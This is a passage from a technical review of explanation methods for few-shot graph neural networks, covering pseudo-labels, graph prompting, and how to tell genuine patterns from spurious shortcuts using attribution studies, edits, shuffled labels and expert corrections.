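On some datasets all the scores look poor. DBLP has three classes, so an uninformative subgraph, on which the model gave each class the same probability, would have a KL divergence of at most $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The best explainer scored 1.80, which is worse. This comparison assumes that the software follows the printed formula. The text mentions a symmetric version of the divergence, which has no such limit.

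On Cora, 94.6% of BAED's subgraphs contained a labelled node, compared with 2.5% of those from random walks. But random walks are a weak comparison. Unlabelled nodes start with equal probabilities for every class, so only labelled nodes give the network any information about classes. A search for the nearest labelled node would therefore be a better test.

Citeseer's figure of 94.3% is also hard to explain. A five-node subgraph can reach at most four steps from its starting node. With 2.85 links per document, about 36 other documents lie within four steps, so the chance that at least one of them has a label is only 30%. Heavily cited documents would raise that chance, but probably not to 94%.

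### What pseudo-labels assume

Belief propagation with a high $\epsilon$ assumes that linked nodes usually share a class. This is often true of citations, since papers tend to cite others on the same topic. The assumption may fail for fraud, because a fraudster can transact mostly with honest customers. In the three-node example, if A were a known fraudster and B and C its victims, belief propagation would give B an 82% probability of being a fraudster and C a 76% probability.

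The network then learns these pseudo-labels, and its explanation for B would highlight the link to A. This explanation would be faithful to the method, and an investigator might find it convincing, but B would still be innocent. The explanation can't reveal the mistake because the assumption that caused it is built into the pseudo-labels.

There are also too few true labels to test the assumption well. On Cora, the chance that both ends of an edge are labelled is about 0.01 × 0.01, so on average only about half an edge out of 5,429 can be used to check whether linked documents share a class. A user would need outside knowledge or would have to label some neighbours deliberately. The assumption may fail on Wiki, because the source Chen and colleagues cite for that dataset is a paper on graphs where neighbours often differ in class. BAED's accuracy on Wiki was only 0.176, against 0.161 for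 the best competitor.

Pseudo-labels can help if the method is selective. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* added only the most confident predicted labels to the training set, some from random walks and some from the network itself. With 1% of the labels, combining both sources raised accuracy from 56.9% to 69.9% on Cora and from 46.5% to 59.1% on Citeseer. According to the same paper, adding too many pseudo-labels introduces noise. BAED gives every node a pseudo-label, but a node far from any labelled node gets nearly equal class probabilities, which limits its influence.

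When Guan and colleagues build their training tasks, they compare each node's features with the average of its neighbourhood and mix in less of that average when the two differ. This requires visible features, so it wouldn't work in BAED's setting.

### Whose reasoning BAED explains

BAED contains a support vector machine, an auxiliary network and two runs of belief propagation. The final prediction uses only the selected subgraph, so in that sense the subgraph truly explains the prediction. A user can see from the subgraph that a document got its class because it is linked, through B, to a labelled document on genetic algorithms.

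Chen and colleagues wanted to check whether a model has picked up the right features or has overfitted, and this kind of explanation doesn't help with that. BAED never uses the words in unlabelled documents. It uses the words in labelled documents only through the support vector machine, which on Cora has 1,433 features and 27 examples to learn from. Accidental patterns are most likely to arise there, but the subgraph doesn't show which words the support vector machine relied on. Applying LIME to the support vector machine would reveal more about overfitting.

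If belief propagation makes the predictions, it can also be explained directly. *Scalable Explanation of Inferences on Large Graphs* (2019) introduces GraphExp, which needs no auxiliary network and searches for small subgraphs on which belief propagation gives nearly the same answer as on the full graph. Chen and colleagues included a fast version that gives up some accuracy for speed, and it came close to BAED's best explainer on several datasets. The two tied at 0.030 on Citeseer and scored 1.149 and 1.139 on Wiki.

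### Pretrained and prompted models

Many recent few-shot methods begin with a network trained on unlabelled graphs and use the labels only to adapt it. According to the survey *Graph Prompting for Graph Learning Models* (2025), *graph prompting* keeps the pretrained network frozen and trains only a few added vectors, called prompts. This suits tasks with few labels because there are fewer numbers to fit. Since the network itself does not change, a user can also run the same explainer with and without the prompt, and any difference between the two explanations shows how the labels changed the model's behaviour.

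Prompts can make it less clear which graph the explanation should describe. *Unified Graph Prompt Learning via Low-Rank Graph Message Prompting* (2026) lists prompting methods that add vectors to the node features, change the edge weights or alter the graph's structure. With these methods, the frozen network receives a different graph from the one in the data.

In the earlier example, citation A added 3 to the class score and citation B added 1. Suppose a prompt reduces the weight of A's edge to 0.2 and leaves B's at 1. Saliency calculated on the prompted graph is still 3 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first. But deleting A from the original data lowers the score by 0.6, while deleting B lowers it by 1, so a user who wants to know which citation mattered more should see B ranked first. The explainer should therefore treat the prompt as part of the model and calculate its scores on the original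 graph. If the prompt adds an edge, an explanation of the prompted graph could also include a citation that doesn't exist.

It is also unclear why prompts work. *One Prompt Fits All* (2025) notes that researchers have no shared understanding of how they interact with pretrained models. For graph models built on language models or on models for tables, *Training Graph Foundation Models on The Web Graph* (2026) argues that it is difficult to tell whether performance comes from the borrowed model or from learning about graphs. Deleting the edges, as suggested earlier for flat models, would partly answer this for a particular prediction. If the class score hardly changes, the model is relying mainly on the node's own features, and an explanation made of edges would mean little.

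TAGE suits pretrained networks well because its explainer is trained without knowing the task. For ToxCast, a molecular dataset with 167 tasks, Xie and colleagues point out that PGExplainer would have to be trained 167 times and TAGE only once. They argue that explaining the pretraining task instead wouldn't work, because it has too little to do with the later tasks. TAGE could have trouble with a prompt that changes the input graph, since it would then be explaining graphs unlike those it was trained on.

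In *in-context learning*, the labels are part of the model's input. VISION, proposed by Guan and colleagues, receives the labelled support set along with the nodes to classify, and predicts in one pass without adjusting any weights. An explainer for such a model can delete a labelled example, or change its label, and measure how the prediction changes, whereas an ordinary network would have to be retrained. If a prediction depends almost entirely on one of ten labelled examples, the user would know which label to check first.

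## Telling genuine patterns from spurious ones with few labels

Chen and colleagues want explanations to show whether a few-shot model has picked up the right features. A faithful explanation can't show this by itself, because someone also has to decide whether the highlighted pattern is genuine, which is much harder with few labels.

### From an explanation to a verdict

Suppose a model trained on ten molecules classifies a new compound as mutagenic, and an explainer highlights its nitro group. To conclude that the model has learned a genuine pattern, a user has to accept four premises:

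1. The explanation is faithful, so the model did use the highlighted atoms.
2. The highlighted atoms correspond to a pattern that someone can state, such as "contains a nitro group".
3. Someone can judge whether this pattern determines the label.
4. The finding holds for other molecules too.

A shortage of labels doesn't directly weaken the premise about faithfulness, at least for explainers that never use labels.

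An explanation marks atoms in one molecule but doesn't give a general rule, so the pattern can be hard to state. A highlighted nitro group, for example, could fit "contains a nitro group", "contains nitrogen" or "has a nitro group on a ring". A user can test which rule the model follows by running it on edited molecules, which requires no labels. But a model trained on ten examples may also combine dozens of weak, accidental clues, in which case no short description fits.

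Having few labels most affects a user's ability to judge whether a pattern is genuine. With thousands of labelled molecules, a user could check how often compounds with a nitro group are mutagenic. Ten labels provide very little evidence about this, so the user has to rely on what chemists already know.

The premise about other molecules claims both that the model uses the pattern in them and that the pattern correlates with the label there. Unlabelled molecules are enough to check the first claim, but the second requires labelled ones.

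### How many labels it takes to see an exception

A labelled example exposes a spurious pattern when the pattern disagrees with the label. If the pattern agrees with the label in a share $a$ of all cases, and the labelled examples are a random sample, the chance that $n$ of them contain no exception is $a^n$. For a pattern that agrees 90% of the time, this chance is 0.35 with ten labels and 0.005 with fifty. A 95% chance of seeing at least one exception requires 29 labels.

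| Agreement with the label | No exception in 10 labels | No exception in 50 labels | Labels needed for a 95% chance of an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.00001 | 14 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.005 | 29 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.08 | 59 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 299 |

Spurious-Motif, a common test dataset, has a spurious pattern built in. *Learning from shortcut* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes each graph as a motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) joined to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel), where only the motif determines the label. In the most biased version, each motif comes with its usual base 90% of the time, so in about a third of random ten-graph samples, the base would predict the label as well as the motif does.

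An exception alone doesn't show that a pattern is spurious, because the label may be wrong or the pattern may be genuine but imperfect. If 5% of labels are wrong, a set of 29 labels has a 77% chance of containing at least one error, so even a perfect pattern would usually seem to have an exception.

The calculation also assumes that the source of the labels contains exceptions. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which every training graph of one class contains purple nodes and every training graph of the other contains cyan ones. The test graphs contain neither. More labels from the training source would never reveal that colour is a shortcut. Extra labels help rule out patterns that fit by accident, but not a shortcut present throughout the source, which could arise if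 a laboratory tested only one family of compounds for toxicity.

### Reading a digit from its background

In Peng and colleagues' experiments, CAL used the background to classify handwritten digits, which shows how hard it can be to tell genuine patterns from spurious ones. Each image is a graph of 75 *superpixels*, or patches of neighbouring pixels. With GIN, meta-trained CAL had the highest accuracy of eight models, at 0.689, compared with 0.654 for the next best. But CAL's explanation AUC, measured against the digit's superpixels, was only 0.171.

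An AUC that far below 0.5 means that CAL had learned to tell the digit from the background but consistently ranked the background higher. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.829, slightly better than MSE-GNN's 0.822. Peng and colleagues suggest that CAL ranked the background higher because it has no limit on the size of its explanations, so it favours whichever part contains more information.

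Whether this pattern is spurious is debatable. The background is everything except the digit, so its outline identifies the digit as fully as the digit's own shape does. The pattern will hold on new images of the same kind, and by that standard it is genuine, but it could fail on digits written over a photograph or on patterned paper.

In CPatchMNIST, a variant that Younesian and colleagues used, the colour of two corner superpixels depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A model that relies on those corners is using a spurious pattern. In both datasets, a faithful explanation would highlight background and get a low AUC, so harmless and harmful reliance on the background can't be distinguished by the score, but they can be distinguished by changing the colours.

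It is not certain that CAL used the background, because Peng and colleagues inferred this from pictures of the explanations. The usual deletion test would not help much, since deleting the digit's superpixels leaves a hole of the same shape, from which a model could still identify the digit. Recolouring the background would be a better test. The preference for the background also varied across networks. With GraphSAGE, CAL's explanation AUC averaged 0.661 with a standard deviation of 0.229, so some runs may have favoured the digit and others the background.

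An expert shown CAL's explanations would probably have rejected the most accurate model in the comparison.

### Near-perfect accuracy with the wrong chemistry

Plentiful labels and high accuracy don't guarantee that a model has learned a genuine pattern either. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) studied models that predict whether a molecule binds to a protein. Since nobody knows the full rules of binding, they invented 16 rules, such as "contains a fluoride and a carbonyl", and labelled real molecules accordingly. As in Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues' tasks, each combination of chemical groups had 1,200 molecules.

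They trained two kinds of graph network on each rule and explained the predictions with integrated gradients. The table shows results for the graph convolutional network. The model AUC measures how well the network separated binders from non-binders among new molecules, and the attribution AUC measures how well the explanations picked out the atoms in the rule.

| Rule for binding | Model AUC | Attribution AUC |
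|---|---|---|
| Phenyl (a benzene ring) | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| Alcohol, no fluoride and no ether | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Fluoride, unbranched alkane, and either a primary amine or no alcohol | 0.999 | 0.67 |

A low attribution AUC could mean that the explanations were wrong or that the model had learned the wrong rule. McCloskey and colleagues tried to find out which by editing molecules where the explanation had highlighted unexpected atoms. One molecule contained an amine, an ether and a phenyl, and the model gave it a 0.97 probability of binding. When they inserted a carbon between the amine and the wrongly highlighted atoms, the predicted probability fell to 0.20, although the new molecule still satisfied the correct rule. In another case, changing one highlighted double bond lowered the probability from 0.97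 to 0.018, again without breaking the correct rule.

They found at least one such edit for every rule that lacked a high attribution AUC, and concluded that the explanations were more trustworthy than the models. The individual edits are convincing, but the general conclusion would be stronger if they had searched equally hard for edits that fooled the models with high attribution AUCs, since most neural networks can be fooled somehow.

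McCloskey and colleagues then tried a rule that chemists might propose for a real protein, ADRB2. It required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged amine. Under this rule, the dataset had 934 binders and 14,290 non-binders. The model AUC was 1.0, but the attribution AUC was 0.11, and the explanations consistently highlighted only the charged amine. The researchers also edited a binder so that it no longer satisfied the rule, and its predicted probability of binding barely moved, from 0.999 to 0.995. This edit is again better evidence than the attribution AUC, which is an average that non-binders may dominate.

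The test molecules couldn't expose these faults because they came from the same biased collection as the training molecules. A few-shot model tested on a handful of held-out examples has the same problem, with less data. When training on the 16 rules, McCloskey and colleagues filled two thirds of each batch with a blank molecule, labelled as a binder half of the time, to give integrated gradients a neutral baseline. Users can't do this with a network that has already been trained, which limits how far the method carries over to such networks.

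### Whether people notice an unknown shortcut

McCloskey and colleagues knew the correct rule, so they could see when an explanation departed from it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where users don't know what to look for. They worked with image models, not graph networks, and say the results may not carry over to other kinds of data.

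In one study, researchers planted a signal in the training images of one class. For example, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray from the pre-puberty group. Other signals were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a model used the signal, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the planted signal. They called a model spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for any signal.

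When an X-ray contained the tag, explanations of the spurious model highlighted it fairly well. Across four methods, their similarity to an ideal explanation was between 0.65 and 0.81 (1 means identical). But explanations of the normal model also highlighted the tag, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, although that model didn't rely on it. All four methods performed poorly on the blur, even when the tester knew about it.

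On X-rays without the tag, the explanations of the two models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations wouldn't alert a user. By their own scale, though, a similarity between 0.2 and 0.4 is weak, so the explanations did differ for three methods. They don't compare two normal models trained with different seeds, whose explanations might differ just as much. In any case, a user with only one model couldn't see such a difference.

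They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The answers ranged from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for the spurious models:

| Explanation shown | Users not warned about spurious signals | Users warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 3 | 3 |
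| TCAV (importance of concepts the user chooses) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made unwarned users more hesitant, but only warned users with TCAV rejected the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a paper on the same question, is more optimistic. It argues that some explainers may detect an unknown spurious signal, and proposes a measure that can compare all types of explainer in that case. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because a person looking at pictures may miss a difference that the measure detects.

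For graphs, the practical lesson is to write down suspected shortcuts before looking at any explanation. This works for a known laboratory artefact but is less useful against accidental patterns in a set of ten examples, because nobody can list those in advance.

### Self-explaining models that don't explain themselves

Self-explaining models can give unfaithful explanations even though they predict from the part they select. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, found limitations in several such models and in the measures of faithfulness. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, show a more serious failure, in which the explanations can be entirely unrelated to how the model infers the label.

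Many self-explaining models can produce these empty explanations and still be as accurate as any model could be, so testing accuracy on more labelled examples wouldn't expose them. Most existing faithfulness measures can miss them too. Azzolin et al. report that an attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, and that they also arise unintentionally. They propose a new measure that marks these explanations as unfaithful.

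The choice of measure matters for ordinary models as well. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, found that an explanation can be faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) combines two that resemble fidelity− and fidelity+. *Sufficiency* is high if the prediction survives changes outside the explanation, and *necessity* is high if it doesn't survive changes to the explanation. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

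$$\text{Faith} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Suf} \cdot \text{Nec}}{\text{Suf} + \text{Nec}}$$

The paper proves that on some tasks the smallest subgraph that identifies the class gets a score of zero. A molecule with two nitro groups shows how this could happen. If either group is enough for the prediction, an explanation containing just one is fully sufficient, but altering that group doesn't change the prediction, so its necessity and the combined score are both zero. A user who reads that explanation as "the model relies on this group" would be wrong about this molecule but right about the kind of pattern the model uses.

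### Editing the pattern

The switching test that Adebayo and colleagues used needs no labels and could be adapted to graphs. A user could take 100 unlabelled molecules that lack a nitro group and that the model calls harmless, attach a nitro group to each, and count how many the model now calls mutagenic. This count would show how widely the model relies on the group, which a single explanation can't show.

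Adebayo and colleagues call the result a "spurious score", but it measures reliance of any kind, so a model that has correctly learned that nitro groups cause mutations would also score highly.

Another problem with edits, McCloskey and colleagues warn, is that dropping an atom may leave a molecule that breaks the rules of valency, and the model may react to that instead of to the missing atom. Comparing the results with those of a different edit helps show whether an effect is specific to one group. If attaching a nitro group switches 70 of the 100 predictions and attaching a methyl group switches 60, most of the effect is not specific to nitro.

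An edit can show, without a laboratory test, that a model is wrong if an expert knows the edited molecule's true label. For example, moving a nitro group off an aromatic ring can make a mutagenic compound harmless. If a chemist is sure that it does so for a particular compound but the model's prediction stays the same, the model has missed a change that affects mutagenicity.

### Retraining, shuffling and relabelling

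Retraining with new random seeds shows whether the model learns the same pattern from the same labels each time. Leaving out one labelled example at a time adds limited evidence, because a pattern that separates all ten examples by accident also separates any nine of them. Ten new labelled examples would be far more informative, because a feature as random as a coin toss that fitted the first ten has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting the next ten in the same way. However, a user who had those new labels could test the pattern on them directly, without retraining.

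When a network learns a pattern may also indicate whether the pattern is genuine. Yue and colleagues assume that networks learn shortcuts first, and train a separate network for only about three passes through the data to capture them. A user could apply the same idea by comparing explanations from early and late in training. The assumption is less reliable with ten labels, since an accidental pattern isn't necessarily easier to learn than a genuine one.

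Shuffling the labels tests whether the real ones contain any signal. Ten examples, five from each class, can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. The user retrains the model on the shuffled splits and compares its accuracy on left-out examples, or a similar result, with that from the real labels. If the real labels do better than all 125 alternatives, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 126. With two examples per class there are only three splits, so the test can't show much.

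A tidy explanation or a perfect fit is not evidence that a pattern is genuine, because a few-shot model can usually fit shuffled labels too. Comparing accuracy on held-out examples with real and shuffled labels can expose an accidental pattern, but not a shortcut that runs through the whole data source. For example, if every graph of one class in the source happens to contain purple nodes and no other graph does, those nodes will predict the real labels perfectly and the shuffled ones badly, just as a genuine pattern would.

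McCloskey and colleagues suggest replacing the real labels with ones generated from a hypothesis. The user states the hypothesis as a rule, such as "a charged amine and a benzene ring", labels every molecule by it, trains a model and checks whether the model's explanations recover the rule. These labels require no experiments. To imitate a few-shot task, one could draw many sets of ten molecules and count how often the model learns the rule. If it rarely did, ten labels would be too few for this model to learn the pattern reliably, even if the hypothesis is correct. Success wouldn't show that the hypothesis is true, since the user generated the labels from it.

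### Asking an expert

An expert's correction can carry more information than a class label, because it says which part of the graph matters. Younesian and colleagues use such corrections to retrain the model. The expert marks each node of a graph as relevant ($e_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($e_j = 0$), and training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\lambda\, \frac{\sum_j (1 - e_j)\, s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

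Here $s_j$ is the model's gradient for node $j$, so the fraction is the share of squared gradient that falls on irrelevant nodes. If an irrelevant purple node has a gradient of 3 and two relevant nodes each have a gradient of 1, the share is 9/11, or about 0.82. Training pushes this share towards zero.

On the dataset with purple and cyan nodes, four types of network had test accuracies of 51% to 60% without corrections, which is close to guessing. With corrections for all 700 training graphs, they reached 71% to 74%. The standard deviations over five runs were 18 to 21 points, so the method probably worked in some runs and failed in others. The purple and cyan nodes were also easy for the method to target, since their colour feature had a value of 100 instead of the usual 1.

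Because correcting 700 graphs is a lot of work, Younesian and colleagues tried correcting only about 110. One strategy picked the graphs whose explanations were concentrated on the fewest nodes, on the theory that simple shortcuts produce confident explanations. This gave accuracies of 50% to 67%, while choosing at random gave 53% to 69%. On the digit graphs, the same strategy beat random choice for three of the four networks. Results varied so much between runs that neither finding is firm. The researchers also note that correcting an explanation may not help if it misrepresents what the model does.

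Younesian and colleagues acknowledge that experts may not know the true cause, but expect them to recognise parts that the model should avoid. That seems right for a hospital tag or a laboratory's batch number. For an unfamiliar group of atoms, an expert can say only that no known mechanism links it to the label, so the pattern could be either a coincidence in ten examples or a discovery.

### Choosing which examples to label

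A few new labels are most useful on examples where a suspected spurious pattern and the alternative predict different things. Suppose the model relies on chlorine, a chemist believes that nitro groups are the real cause, and the two rules agree on 900 of 1,000 unlabelled molecules. Testing molecules at random would take 29 tests for a 95% chance of reaching one where the rules disagree. Testing one of the 100 molecules where they disagree is enough to contradict one of the rules. Testing three or four of them guards against a laboratory error, and if the results are mixed, neither rule is enough on its own.

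This can refute the chlorine pattern but can't prove that the nitro pattern is genuine, because both might correlate with a third pattern that nobody has considered. If the user has no rival pattern in mind, molecules on which retrained models disagree are a good place to start, since at least one model must be wrong about each one.

A standard approach is to label the examples about which the model is least certain. This can miss a shortcut, because the model may be very confident whenever the shortcut is present. When Younesian and colleagues chose graphs for correction this way, the results were worse than with random choice for all four networks on the digit graphs, but better for two of the four on the coloured ones.

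If the collection contains no molecule on which the rules disagree, a chemist has to make one or find data from another source. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, start from the idea that a genuine pattern should still hold in data from a different source. They divide molecules into four groups by a property such as weight, train a network on one group and test it on the others. To score an explainer, they retrain the network with a penalty for using nodes outside the explainer's explanations. The score is the relative improvement in accuracy on the other groups, so a rise from 0.60 to 0.66 would give 10%.

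Like the AUC, this score can be low for a faithful explainer if the original model relied on an accidental pattern. The method also needs labels in every group, which a few-shot task doesn't have. An alternative that needs fewer labels is to label a few more molecules unlike the first ten, such as heavier ones if those were light, and check whether the pattern still predicts the result.
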